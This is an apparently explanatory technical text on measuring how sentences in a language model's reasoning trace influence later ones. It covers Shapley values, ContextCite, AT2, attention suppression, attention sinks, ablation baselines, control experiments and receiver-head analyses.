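Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, divide an outcome among several contributors. To compute them for sentences, imagine starting with all d sentences hidden and making them readable one by one in a random order. A sentence's Shapley value is the average improvement when its turn comes, over all possible orders. If v(S) is the log odds of a token when the model can read only the sentences in S, the value of sentence i is:

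$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

N is the set of all d sentences. In the example with two mentions of the 4, the first mention to become readable raises the log odds by 4.86, and the other adds 0.42. Each mention comes first in half of the orders, so each gets the average, 2.64. The two values add up to the full drop of 5.28, and neither mention looks irrelevant.

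However, two sentences that independently contributed 2.64 each would get the same values. Shapley values therefore don't show whether sentences duplicate or complement each other. They also split the credit for a fact among all its mentions, so if the model writes the 4 ten times, each mention may seem unimportant.

An exact calculation for 143 source sentences needs one pass for each possible subset, or about 10⁴³ passes. Averaging over 100 random orders takes about 14,300. Most of those passes hide a large part of the trace, so the model may no longer behave normally.

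### Fitting a model to random ablations

ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, needs far fewer passes. It removes a random subset of the sources, half of them on average, and records the log odds of the original response. It repeats this with different random subsets, then fits a linear model that predicts the log odds from which sources were present. A penalty in the fit pushes small weights to zero, and the remaining weights are the influence scores.

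In one ContextCite example, 32 random ablations were enough for a prompt with 98 sentences. The number needed grows roughly with k log d, where d is the number of sources and k is the number that matter, so doubling the sources from 98 to 196 raises it by only about 15% if k stays the same. Across question answering and summarization with two models, ContextCite identified influential sources better than attention weights, gradients or similarity of meaning. It also did better than a regression designed to estimate Shapley values, especially with few ablations.

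The approach could be adapted to a reasoning trace by hiding random sets of sentences from all later tokens and fitting a separate linear model for each target, using the same forward passes for all targets. But a reasoning trace may be harder than a prompt full of documents, because few of those documents matter to any one answer, while a calculation can fail if half of its steps are missing.

Random ablations handle two mentions of a fact well. In the example, the best linear fit gives each a weight of 2.64, the same as its Shapley value. With five mentions, any one of them matters only if the other four are missing, which happens in one out of 16 ablations. All five are missing in only one out of 32, so a set of 32 ablations has about a 36% chance of containing no such case. The method could then miss the fact. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspect that the linear model may fail when many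 sources repeat the same information, and they suggest checking its predictions on ablations not used in the fit.

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduces AT2, a later method that needs even less computation. AT2 uses random ablations on a set of training examples to learn a coefficient for each attention head, based on how well that head's attention weights predict influence. To score a source in a new text, it adds up the attention the source receives from all heads, weighted by these coefficients, so it needs no new ablations. The paper uses AT2 to trace final answers to parts of a model's reasoning as well as to documents, and finds that it performs about as well as methods that run many ablations per example. Because its scores are predictions of what suppression would do, AT2 is better for finding candidate links than for confirming a particular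 one.

The table compares the costs for a trace of 144 sentences.

| Method | Passes after the baseline | Repeated facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One sentence at a time | 143 | Often missed |
| One chosen group | 1 | Found if the group contains every mention |
| All others, with one sentence already hidden | 142 | Finds substitutes for that sentence |
| All pairs | 10,153 | Found if there are only two mentions |
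| Shapley values, 100 random orders | About 14,300 | Credit divided among the mentions |
| Sparse linear model | 32 to 256 in published tests | Found if there are only a few mentions |
| AT2 | None, after training | Depends on what the heads attend to |

A sensible approach is to start with one sentence at a time and use the methods that need more computation only where a low score is surprising.

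### What a low score means

If sentence 1 of the box trace scores close to zero for sentence 3, the model hardly needed to read sentence 1 to predict the words of sentence 3, given the rest of the text. The model still might not have reached 14 without sentence 1, because the 7 came from the 4. It may also have read sentence 1 when it wrote sentence 3, and used something else only when suppression took sentence 1 away.

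A low score is stronger evidence of no direct influence if it stays low when the researcher also hides every restatement of the source and every sentence from which the model could work out the same fact. In the box trace, though, hiding sentence 2 along with sentence 1 removes the 7 as well as a clue to the 4. That would probably make "14" much less likely, but it wouldn't show that sentence 3 had used sentence 1. The researcher has to compare the result with that of hiding sentence 2 alone. If "14" is equally unlikely in both runs, sentence 1 added nothing that sentence 3 could use, even without the 7. To find out whether the answer depended on the 4, the researcher has to change that number and let the model write the rest again.

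## Unusual internal states and the controls that detect them

A high score can also be misleading. During training, the model could attend to every earlier token, so it never had to continue a text in which one sentence was present but blocked from attention. If blocking a sentence disrupts the model's processing more generally, its predictions may change even at words unrelated to that sentence, and the score will include that change as if it were influence.

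Bogdan and colleagues raise this objection. Their method assumes that suppression causes no problematic out-of-distribution behaviour, meaning behaviour caused by internal states unlike any that occurred in training. They also list as a limitation that suppression "effectively requires the model to process out-of-distribution information". As a check, they compare their scores with those from resampling, which doesn't need this assumption. Agreement suggests that the scores reflect some real influence, but it can't show how much of any one score comes from disruption.

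### How hiding a sentence disturbs the model

When the researcher hides a sentence, the softmax moves that sentence's attention to other tokens, and the effect depends on what those tokens contain. In the trace about binary digits, for example, an attention head that normally attends to the latest statement of the answer might attend to "20 bits" if the researcher hides "Now, according to this, it's 19 bits". The model would then lose the right number and also receive a wrong one. The score includes both effects, although only the first is a loss of information.

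The gap in positions and the references to the hidden sentence are also unlike ordinary text. Each layer passes these irregularities to the next, so a small disturbance in an early layer can grow.

### Attention sinks

Some tokens, called attention sinks, receive a lot of attention despite containing little information. The first token of the text is usually one. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that in LLaMA and other widely used models, the first token often gets the most attention in 98% of heads.

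*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) explains attention to the first token as a way for a head to do almost nothing. Attention weights have to add up to one, so a head can't ignore all tokens when none is relevant, but it can put most of its weight on a token whose value vector adds very little. For example, one head in the first layer of Gemma 7B, an open Google model, appears to become active only when the previous token is an apostrophe.

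Suppose a head puts 95% of its weight on a sink with a value of 0.1 and 5% on other tokens with an average value of 5 (single numbers again instead of vectors). Its output is 0.345. If the researcher masks the sink before the softmax, all the weight goes to the other tokens and the output rises to 5, more than 14 times as much. A head that was nearly inactive makes a large contribution, even though the sink carried almost no information.

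Losing the sink can ruin a model's predictions. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes how Xiao and colleagues discovered this when they kept only the most recent tokens in a model's cache to save memory. As soon as the first few tokens dropped out, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts a text) rose by orders of magnitude. Keeping four initial tokens fixed the problem.

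A second interpretation is that the model uses sinks to store information it retrieves later. If that is right, hiding a sink removes this information and also disrupts the heads, and the two effects are hard to separate.

### Which sentences are most exposed

The first sentence of the prompt is the most exposed to this problem, which is another reason to leave its first token readable. But some models also have sinks in the middle of a text. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) found them at positions 1,120, 2,768 and 9,530 when "DeepSeek-14B" worked on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Bogdan and colleagues presumably used this model, and their average trace was long enough to include the first two positions. The vectors at these sinks were at least ten times as long as those at an average token. Secondary sinks also appeared in Qwen2.5,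 Qwen3 and QwQ, but were absent or very weak in small base models.

An ordinary-looking sentence could produce a dark column in an influence matrix just because it contains an attention sink. Punctuation can cause a milder version of this problem. Almost every sentence ends with a punctuation token, and *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) notes that these tokens can become local sinks.

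Some newer models have components meant to make sinks unnecessary. One design adds a gate that lets a head output nothing. Another adds a learned parameter that absorbs unneeded attention, but *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) found that the first token remained the main sink in some heads even with such a parameter. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traced the sink in that model to three interacting components, and noted that other models lacking one or another of these components still have sinks. Researchers should therefore look for sinks in the model being studied instead of assuming that they work as they do in other models.

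One criterion in the survey counts a token as a sink if the total attention it receives exceeds the average for all tokens by a large factor, such as 1,000. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* suggests looking for high attention weights combined with short value vectors. If a source sentence contains a sink, the researcher can suppress the sentence twice, once with the sink hidden and once with it readable. A large difference between the scores is a warning that the result depends heavily on hiding the sink. The lower score isn't necessarily the right one, because a full stop that acts as a sink may also hold some of the sentence's content.

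### What replaces the missing information

Researchers have had a similar debate about ablation, which means disabling part of a model to find out what depends on it. Some value still has to replace the disabled part's output, and the choice of value affects the result.

| Method | What replaces the component's normal output |
| --- | --- |
| Zero ablation | Zero |
| Mean ablation | Its average over many inputs |
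| Resample ablation | Its output on another, randomly chosen input |
| Counterfactual ablation | Its output on a similar input without the relevant information |
| Optimal ablation | A constant chosen to keep the model's predictions as close to normal as possible |

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) introduced the last method and distinguishes two kinds of damage. Deletion removes information the model needed, while spoofing inserts misleading information, which makes the model treat the input as a different one or puts it in an incoherent state. The head that switches from "19 bits" to "20 bits" is an example of spoofing.

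To reduce spoofing, they choose the replacement value a that minimizes the average loss:

$$a^*=\arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_X\,\mathcal{L}\bigl(\mathcal{M}_A(X,a),\,\mathcal{M}(X)\bigr)$$

Here 𝓜(X) is the model's normal prediction for input X, and 𝓜_A(X, a) is its prediction when the constant a replaces component A. The loss 𝓛 measures the difference between the two predictions. Since a is the same for every input, it can't contain information about any particular input. If another method also removes all this information but produces a higher loss, the extra loss must come from spoofing.

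Li and Janson measured this for the attention heads and feed-forward parts of GPT-2 small on sentences with two names. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. By their reasoning, spoofing accounted for nearly 90% of the typical effect of zero ablation. Optimal ablation can also leave some spoofing, because every available constant may convey some information to the model.

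These percentages don't carry over directly to attention suppression, which is closer to a form of mean ablation. If α_j is the weight on token j, v_j its value vector and α_S the total weight on the source, masking before the softmax has the same effect within one head as replacing every value vector in the source with:

$$\bar v=\frac{1}{1-\alpha_S}\sum_{j\notin S}\alpha_j v_j$$

Masking a source sentence before the softmax is equivalent to replacing its value vectors with the attention-weighted average of the other value vectors the head reads. Setting the source's weights to zero after the softmax is equivalent to replacing its value vectors with zero. Masking therefore changes the head's output less when the rest of the text is similar to the source, but it works badly for an attention sink, whose value vector is very different from the average.

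The choice of baseline matters less in some cases than in others. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) got the same result whether it replaced attention patterns with uniform or average ones. *FlyHack* (2026), which studies a model of the fly's visual system, treats zero, mean and counterfactual replacement as separate causal questions. In one test, the measured effects of mean replacement had a rank correlation of 0.57 with estimates designed for mean replacement, but only 0.12 with estimates designed for zero replacement.

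For sentences, a researcher could replace the source's keys and values with averages from many traces, or with those of another sentence of the same length. Later tokens would then have something to attend to at those positions. But another sentence would bring its own content, so using one would reduce the gap at the risk of more spoofing.

### Unusual states are not always misleading

Measuring how unusual the model's internal vectors become under suppression isn't enough to answer the objection. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common interventions do push vectors outside their natural range, but that the change is harmless if it doesn't affect the rest of the model. The change is "pernicious" if it activates pathways that the model doesn't normally use. Whether it does harm also depends on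 the claim being tested, since an unusual state may be acceptable for showing that a prediction depends on access to a sentence, but not for showing which mechanism normally produces that prediction.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether distance from normal vectors can identify the harmful cases. They added hidden pathways to four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts and switched on only when an intervention pushed the model into an unusual state. The researchers could then turn the pathways off to see exactly which interventions had produced the expected answer through them.

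In a task about choosing "he" or "she", two standard distance measures were worse than chance at identifying misleading interventions, because these tended to be closer to normal vectors than the other interventions were. A different test did much better. It forced units later in the model back into their normal range and measured how much of the decision disappeared. But it was unreliable when every unit stayed within its own range and only the combination was abnormal.

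These experiments replaced internal vectors rather than hiding text. Attention suppression would produce the corresponding error if the model reached the same prediction only through an unusual internal computation. The influence score would then be too low, so disruption can make influence look weaker as well as stronger.

### Controls for a single score

No measure of unusualness is conclusive, so it is better to create a similar disturbance without removing relevant information and see how much the predictions change. The table lists five ways to check a score.

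| Control | What it can rule out | What remains possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suppress an irrelevant sentence of equal length | Any missing sentence of that length would have the same effect | The source receives more attention or contains a sink |
| Insert a filler sentence, then suppress it | A gap at that place is enough to cause the effect | The model treats filler differently from its own text |
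| Weaken attention in steps | The effect appears only when the source is completely unreadable | The remaining attention misleads the model |
| Delete the sentence instead | The gap in positions causes the effect | Missing references, lost sinks and redirected attention |
| Block other edges in the same layers | Any cut in those layers would have the same effect | The chosen edges are unusually disruptive |

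An irrelevant sentence should roughly match the source in length, distance from the target, and attention received. Attention has to match because the amount redirected depends on the sentence's original weight. Real traces contain few clearly irrelevant sentences, so it helps to use several and compare the source with all of them. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) uses a suitable formula for random controls. If k of B controls have at least as large an effect as the item under test, the p-value is (k+1)/(B+1). A source with a larger effect than all 19 of its controls gets a p-value of 0.05, and with fewer controls the p-value can't get that low.

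Inserting filler avoids having to find an irrelevant sentence in the trace. A researcher might insert "The weather was mild that week" into a mathematical trace, padded to the source's token count. The baseline for this control must also contain the filler, because its presence alone changes the predictions. If suppressing the filler gives a geometric mean divergence of 0.004 at the target and suppressing the real source gives 0.020, the source's effect is five times as large. Subtracting 0.004 from 0.020 would be wrong, since KL divergences aren't additive.

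To weaken attention in steps, the researcher adds ln λ to the scores of the source's tokens instead of minus infinity. With λ = 1 nothing changes, and as λ approaches 0 the source becomes unreadable. If the source's original weight in a head is α_S, its new weight is:

$$\alpha_S(\lambda)=\frac{\lambda\alpha_S}{1-\alpha_S+\lambda\alpha_S}$$

The table shows how the source's weight falls in two heads, one that starts at 50% and one that starts at 95%.

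| λ | Head starting at 50% | Head starting at 95% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 66% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 16% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

A sudden change near λ = 0 could come from a breakdown or from a head that had kept most of its attention on the source until then. Plotting the effect against the remaining attention weight helps distinguish the two. For small steps, the change in the written token's log probability is more useful than KL divergence, which always starts out flat because it has its minimum at zero change. An effect that already appears at λ = 0.9 is unlikely to be caused by an unreadable sentence. The absence of an early effect proves little, since a small amount of attention to the source may be enough for the model.

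Comparing masking with deletion is the narrowest test in the list because it checks only for effects of the position gap. If both methods give the same score, the gap probably isn't responsible for it. Both remove the same words and attention sinks, so the comparison can't detect effects of removing those.

### Blocking other edges in the same layers

*Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) gives a detailed example of the last control. The paper studies Laya, a model with 421 million parameters that reads a text and a question and picks one of several options. Each option has a name, such as "billing", and a description. Laya scores each option at a marker token placed in front of it.

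The researchers moved each name to another option's description and counted how often the model followed the correct name instead of the correct description. They then blocked attention from each marker to its own option's name, in all heads of four neighbouring layers. To check that the effect was specific to these attention edges, they also blocked other kinds in the same layers. The table gives the results for layers 14 to 17 of a fine-tuned version, on 320 questions.

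| Blocked edges | Followed the name after the swap | Correct with the original names |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 66.9% | 90.3% |
| Marker to its own name | 16.2% | 90.0% |
| Marker to its own description | 86.2% | 88.4% |
| Marker to the text | 67.5% | 90.3% |
| Marker to other options | 66.9% | 90.3% |
| Marker to the question | 66.6% | 90.9% |
| Name to its description | 71.9% | 89.7% |

Blocking the name edges cut the error rate by about 51 percentage points, while blocking the control edges changed it by at most 5.9 points in any four-layer window. Blocking the descriptions raised it, which general confusion wouldn't easily explain. Depth also mattered, since blocking the name edges in early layers (0 to 7) changed the rate by at most 0.6 points. The main result held on two sets of options that the researchers hadn't used to choose the layers, where the rate fell from 75.0% to 19.4%.

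Redirected attention alone is an unlikely explanation. In the middle layers, markers put an average of 27% of their attention on the question. They put about 12% on their own names, even in the layers where the names received the most. Blocking the question therefore redirected more attention than blocking the names, but it had almost no effect.

The controls changed the results more when Khan and colleagues blocked edges in all 28 layers. Cutting attention from each option's words to the other options raised the rate from 67% to 76%, and accuracy with the original names fell to 86.6%. This matters for reasoning traces because standard attention suppression also covers every layer. The researchers also counted choices, which can stay the same while the model's confidence changes. KL divergence measures such changes, so controls for an influence matrix will probably show larger effects. Unlike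 a reasoning model, Laya can attend in both directions, and its inputs averaged only 101 tokens.

The design can still be adapted to test the link 12→66 in the trace about binary digits. Within the same window of layers, the researcher could first block attention from sentence 66 to sentence 12, then from sentence 66 to other early sentences. If the link is specific, the first run should produce a larger change. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar contrast to study how models connect cultural items with identities. It blocks attention to an item from its associated identity, then from an unrelated one. Controls that compare single heads need further precautions.

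### How far the controls can go

The controls give a rough bound on general disruption if they disturb the model at least as much as hiding the source does. In that case, if hiding a filler sentence barely changes the target, a large score for the source is unlikely to come only from the general effect of hiding a sentence. But hiding the source can also cause disruption specific to it, which hiding a filler sentence can't reproduce. For example, when "19 bits" is hidden, an attention head may attend to "20 bits" instead.

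Huang's results show how an effect can pass one control and fail another. Five heads in GPT-2 affected a copying task far more than randomly chosen heads did, but a larger rerun found no clear evidence that they mattered more for copying than for arithmetic. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their interventions create internal states that never occurred in training, and that a different ablation method might shift the layer boundaries they found. Their controls make it very likely that the model reads the names in those layers, but the exact size of the effect depends on how they blocked attention.

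## Suppression and ablation in single attention heads

Standard attention suppression blocks attention to a sentence in every head at once, so a high score doesn't show which heads had been attending to it. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B has 1,920 heads, and most of them probably contribute little to any particular link between two sentences. To study a single head, a researcher can either remove its whole output or block only its attention to one sentence.

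### Removing a head or cutting its edges

At position i, head h adds this vector to the residual stream:

$$o_i^h=W_O^h\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}^h\,v_j^h$$

Here α is the attention weight that position i gives to position j, v is the value vector at j, and W_O is the matrix that maps the head's result back into the residual stream. Head ablation replaces the head's whole output vector with zero or an average at every position in the text. Head-specific edge knockout adds minus infinity to the attention score only where j is in the source sentence and i predicts a token in the target sentence, and otherwise leaves the head unchanged.

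In a trace of 4,208 tokens, one head has about 8.9 million edges, of which only about 840 join one average sentence to another. Ablating the head therefore disrupts far more than cutting the edges between two sentences, and it measures the effect of the whole head rather than the influence of one sentence on another. Suppose that ablating a head makes the word "leading" less likely in sentence 66 of the trace about binary digits. The head may have been attending to sentence 12, which mentions a leading zero, but it may also have been attending to the problem statement or helping the model process some sentence in between. Cutting only the edges from sentence 66 to sentence 12 rules out these other explanations, but it doesn't show what the head does in the rest of the trace.

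Head ablation tests whether performance on a task depends on the head, while edge knockout tests whether one prediction depends on what the head reads from one sentence. A weak effect from edge knockout is hard to interpret, because the other 1,919 heads can still read that sentence.

Trying every head also takes a lot of compute. Even if one pass covers all the targets of a source sentence, a trace of 144 sentences needs about 275,000 passes. Researchers therefore usually choose promising heads by their attention patterns and intervene only on those.

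### How to find receiver heads

Bogdan and colleagues looked for heads that concentrate the attention of later sentences on a few earlier ones. They call these receiver heads, and they call those earlier sentences broadcasting sentences.

For each head, they average the attention weights over all pairs of tokens in two sentences, which gives one number A(t,s) for the attention that sentence t pays to an earlier sentence s. They then average over the later sentences, leaving out the four directly after s, because nearby sentences attend to each other anyway:

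$$v^h(s)=\operatorname{mean}_{t>s+4}\,A^h(t,s)$$

This gives every sentence a score in every head. To measure how unevenly a head spreads its attention, they compute the kurtosis of its scores. With n sentences, a mean score of m and a standard deviation of σ, the kurtosis is:

$$\kappa^h=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s}\left(\frac{v^h(s)-m}{\sigma}\right)^4$$

The fourth power gives extreme values a large effect on the kurtosis, even if there are only a few of them. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3 (some software subtracts 3, so that it scores 0). The table gives the kurtosis of four invented heads in a trace of 100 sentences.

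| How the head spreads its attention | Kurtosis |
| --- | --- |
| 50 sentences get twice as much as the other 50 | 1.0 |
| 10 sentences get twice as much as the other 90 | 8.1 |
| 1 sentence gets twice as much as the other 99 | 98.0 |
| 1 sentence gets 1% more than the other 99 | 98.0 |

The last two rows have the same value because kurtosis depends only on the shape of the distribution. A head could put nearly all its weight on the first token of the prompt and still count as a receiver head if most of the remaining weight falls on one sentence. The highest possible kurtosis is roughly the number of sentences, so long traces can influence the average across traces more than short ones.

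In R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, for example, the scores of head 6 in layer 36 spike sharply at a few sentences, while most of the other 39 heads in the layer have flatter profiles. Heads with high kurtosis are more common in late layers of this model. R1-Distill-Llama-8B also has some strongly concentrated heads, but they show no such trend across layers.

### Whether the same heads keep appearing

A head could have high kurtosis in one trace by chance. To check this, Bogdan and colleagues computed each head's kurtosis separately for two halves of their ten problems. The two sets of values correlated at 0.67. By the Spearman–Brown formula, which estimates the reliability of a whole test from the correlation between its halves, the averages over all ten problems would have a reliability of about 0.80. That is high enough to treat high kurtosis as a stable property of a head, though part of the correlation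 may come from differences between layers rather than between heads within a layer.

The researchers also tested whether receiver heads favour the same sentences. The average pairwise correlation of sentence scores was 0.60 among the 16 heads with the highest kurtosis, compared with 0.45 among randomly selected heads. The surprisingly high correlation among random heads suggests that much of the agreement comes from a pattern common to most heads, such as a preference for certain positions, and that receiver heads agree only moderately more.

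Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (*Hiding in Plain Sight*, 2026) changed the method to deal with this common pattern. They wanted to find influential sentences in a model's reasoning and delete them, so that competitors couldn't train a good model on the published text. For each trace, they averaged the sentence scores over all heads, subtracted this average profile from each head's scores, and computed the kurtosis of what remained. A head then has high kurtosis only if its attention is concentrated differently from the average head's. In R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the median kurtosis was 7.5, and the top 5% of heads exceeded 23.2. But they used the subtraction only to choose the heads and scored the sentences with the original attention, so the common pattern can still affect which sentences score highest.

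Attention sinks could produce the same kind of agreement between heads. If a sentence in the middle of a trace contains a sink, many heads will have a spike in attention at that sentence. They would look like receiver heads that attend to the same important sentence, even if they pass on almost nothing from it.

### What receiver-head attention predicts

In both models, Bogdan and colleagues found that receiver heads attend most to sentences that make plans, express uncertainty or check earlier work, and little to sentences that carry out calculations. This fits their view that a few high-level sentences organize the reasoning and the calculations follow from them.

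Sentence length may account for part of this difference, because the method corrects for distance but not for length. Suppose a head puts 20% of its attention on the full stop of a sentence and none on its other tokens. Averaged over the sentence, this gives a score of 0.05 if the sentence has four tokens but only 0.005 if it has 40. A remark such as "Hmm, let's see" would score ten times as high as a long calculation whose full stop receives the same attention.

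Receiver-head attention is also a weak predictor of a sentence's measured effects. The researchers averaged each sentence's attention over the top 64 receiver heads and compared it with the sentence's average effect on sentences more than four places later. The mean rank correlation was 0.22 (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.30) when effects were measured by resampling, and it was positive in 18 of the 20 traces. When effects were measured by attention suppression, the mean correlation was 0.19 (0.10 to 0.28). These correlations are too low to identify the important sentences in a single trace. But attention weights take almost no extra computation, so they can still help in choosing which sentences to test first.

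The researchers acknowledge that a sentence's position in the trace complicates these correlations. Attention weights add up to one, so the more sentences there are to read, the less attention each one gets. In their illustration, two broadcasting sentences early in a trace might receive 50% of the attention each, while ten of them later on would receive 10% each. This lowers the scores of late sentences, which share attention with many others from the start. Distance raises the scores of late sentences, because nearer sentences get more attention. In a trace of 120 sentences, sentence 100 is never more than about 20 sentences from a later one, while sentence 20 can be up to about 100 away.

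Bogdan and colleagues see no reason why the two effects should cancel out. They report that exploratory analyses gave no sign that position invalidates their findings, so they made no adjustment beyond excluding the nearest four sentences. A stricter check would recompute the correlations after removing the part of each score that position predicts. If sentences near the start of a trace both attract more attention and have larger effects, position alone could produce a correlation of around 0.2, even if the heads do not track importance.

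### Reasoning models and base models

If receiver heads help a model reason, training a model to reason might strengthen them. Bogdan and colleagues gave the same traces to Qwen-14B, the base model DeepSeek used to make the reasoning model, and found the 16 heads with the highest kurtosis in each model. The highest-ranked sentences got up to 1.8 times as much attention from these heads in the reasoning model as in the base model, and low-ranked sentences got less. The same comparison for R1-Distill-Llama-8B showed no difference. The researchers call their conclusion "somewhat tenuous", which seems right because only one of the two comparisons showed an effect.

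Hartman and colleagues give a further reason to doubt that reasoning training creates this attention pattern. They ran R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, a smaller model from another family, on 128 of the Qwen model's traces and scored every sentence with each model's own receiver heads. They did this before and after training the Llama model on the Qwen model's reasoning.

| | Rank correlation, mathematics | Overlap of top five, mathematics | Rank correlation, general knowledge | Overlap of top five, general knowledge |
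| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| After training | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.31 |

Overlap here means the number of sentences that appear in both top-five lists divided by the number that appear in at least one. An overlap of 0.33 corresponds to the lists sharing about two and a half of their five sentences.

The researchers emphasize the increase, which they interpret as the smaller model inheriting the larger one's important sentences. The values before training seem at least as informative, because a model that had never trained on these traces already ranked their sentences much as the reasoning model did. Some of this agreement may come from sentence position and length, which are the same for both models. The agreement is still compatible with the result for Qwen-14B, because a ranking shows only which sentences get the most attention, and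 training could strengthen a preference that already existed.

### Removing receiver heads

Bogdan and colleagues tested whether receiver heads matter for getting the right answer by removing them and having the model attempt math problems. They chose 32 problems from the MATH dataset that the intact model solved between 10% and 90% of the time, so that accuracy could rise or fall. The model attempted each problem 16 times in each condition, with a limit of 16,384 tokens per attempt. Attempts that reached the limit without an answer counted as wrong.

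They removed the 128, 256 or 512 heads with the highest kurtosis, which is about 7%, 13% or 27% of all heads. As a control, they removed the same number of other heads from each layer, chosen at random. Late layers have more receiver heads, so without this matching they would mostly have been comparing late layers with early ones.

| Heads removed | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without control heads |
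| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 64.1% (56.0 to 72.1) | 64.1% (56.0 to 72.1) |
| 256 | 48.8% (39.3 to 58.3) | 52.7% (43.0 to 62.5) |
| 512 | 27.7% (17.2 to 38.2) | 37.3% (27.5 to 47.1) |

The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals. Removing 128 heads of either kind made no significant difference to accuracy. Removing 512 produced a significant gap of 9.6 percentage points between receiver heads and controls (t = 2.55 with 31 degrees of freedom, p = 0.02). Excluding the unfinished attempts instead of counting them as wrong gave almost the same result, 29% against 39%.

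When the researchers removed 512 heads, more than half of the heads in some late layers were on the list of receiver heads, leaving too few others to serve as matched controls. In those layers, they used the heads with the lowest kurtosis as controls, so some heads were removed in both conditions. For example, if 24 of a layer's 40 heads are receiver heads, the 24 with the lowest kurtosis include eight of them. This overlap probably makes the measured difference too small. The controls in those layers are also not a random sample, and nobody knows whether heads with very low kurtosis are typical in other ways.

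### What such a large ablation can show

The experiment supports the claim that, as a group, the quarter of heads with the highest kurtosis matters somewhat more for accuracy than other heads in the same layers. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the reported t value, is about 2 to 17 points. The evidence is also weaker than p = 0.02 suggests, because the researchers tried three group sizes. Multiplying the p-value by three, a common correction, gives 0.06.

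Removing the receiver heads lowered accuracy by 36.4 points, and removing ordinary heads as a control lowered it by 26.8, nearly three quarters as much. Most of the damage therefore came from removing over a quarter of the model's attention heads, whichever heads they were.

The result for 128 heads is more relevant to the sentence scores. Bogdan and colleagues computed those scores from the top 16, 32 or 64 heads, depending on the analysis, and all of these are among the 128 that the model could lose without a significant drop. The confidence intervals are wide enough that a moderate drop could have gone unnoticed. Still, the heads used to identify "important" sentences don't seem to be necessary for solving the problem.

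The researchers suggest that the model has many chances to correct errors and compensate in traces of more than 10,000 tokens. Other heads may also have taken over, or the top receiver heads may reflect which sentences matter while passing on little of their content. Accuracy alone isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

Another limitation is that the significance test treats only the 32 problems as a random sample. It shows that the difference would probably hold for other problems, but not that it would hold for another random choice of control heads. That choice can matter a great deal. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) reports a preliminary test in which removing a single target head cut accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 60.4% to 2.6% in one model and from 68.8% to 1.4% in another. In the second model, the researchers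 also removed three random early-layer heads, one at a time. Two of these removals barely changed accuracy, but the third lowered it by 45.4 points. The paper therefore draws no conclusion about its target head, and recommends comparing it with 10 to 20 random heads from each range of layers. It also recommends measuring how often the ablated model still produces an answer in the right format, since a model that can't write a readable answer hasn't necessarily lost its ability to reason.

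Together with the 128 heads that made no clear difference, these results show that the number of heads removed is a poor guide to how much an ablation disrupts a model. Some heads are sensitive to any disturbance, and *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) includes a control for this. Removing the heads that its method selected reduced accuracy from 65.63% to zero, while removing random heads reduced it to 37.50%. The researchers then selected heads by how strongly the model reacted to random activations inserted there, which tends to pick out the sensitive ones. Removing those heads reduced accuracy to 12.50% or 28.12%, depending on the selection metric. Much of the gap between the method's heads and random heads could therefore come from general sensitivity. The method's heads also weren't specific to written reasoning, since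 they mattered when the model answered without it.

Gradually increasing the number of removed heads is more informative than testing one or two large groups. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) ranks heads by a measure of how much they combine information rather than preserve it, then removes them one after another from the top of the ranking, from the bottom, and in random order. If the ranking reflects importance for reasoning, accuracy should fall fastest when removal starts from the top. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) similarly increases the number of removed heads from zero to half of all heads, with five random draws at each size. Doing this for receiver heads would show whether the difference from controls starts with the most concentrated heads or only appears once the list includes hundreds of unremarkable ones.

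Whether ablation separates heads by role can also depend on the model. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) assigned heads to roles such as retrieving facts and passing information on, then removed between 8 and 64 heads of each role. In Qwen3, this consistently lowered accuracy much more than removing randomly chosen heads with no assigned role. Mistral got much worse in both cases. In Llama 3.1, removing more than eight heads did little further damage, and the roles were hard to tell apart.

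Even a clear drop in accuracy doesn't establish what a head does. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) studied a family of heads involved in repetition whose scores correlated with how well heads represented abstract concepts. Removing the family lowered accuracy on the task, but the concept representation in later layers stayed intact, and removing random heads damaged it more. The drop in accuracy therefore didn't show that these heads build the representation. Similarly, the fall to 27.7% doesn't show that receiver heads help by carrying information from broadcasting sentences, since they may help in some other way.

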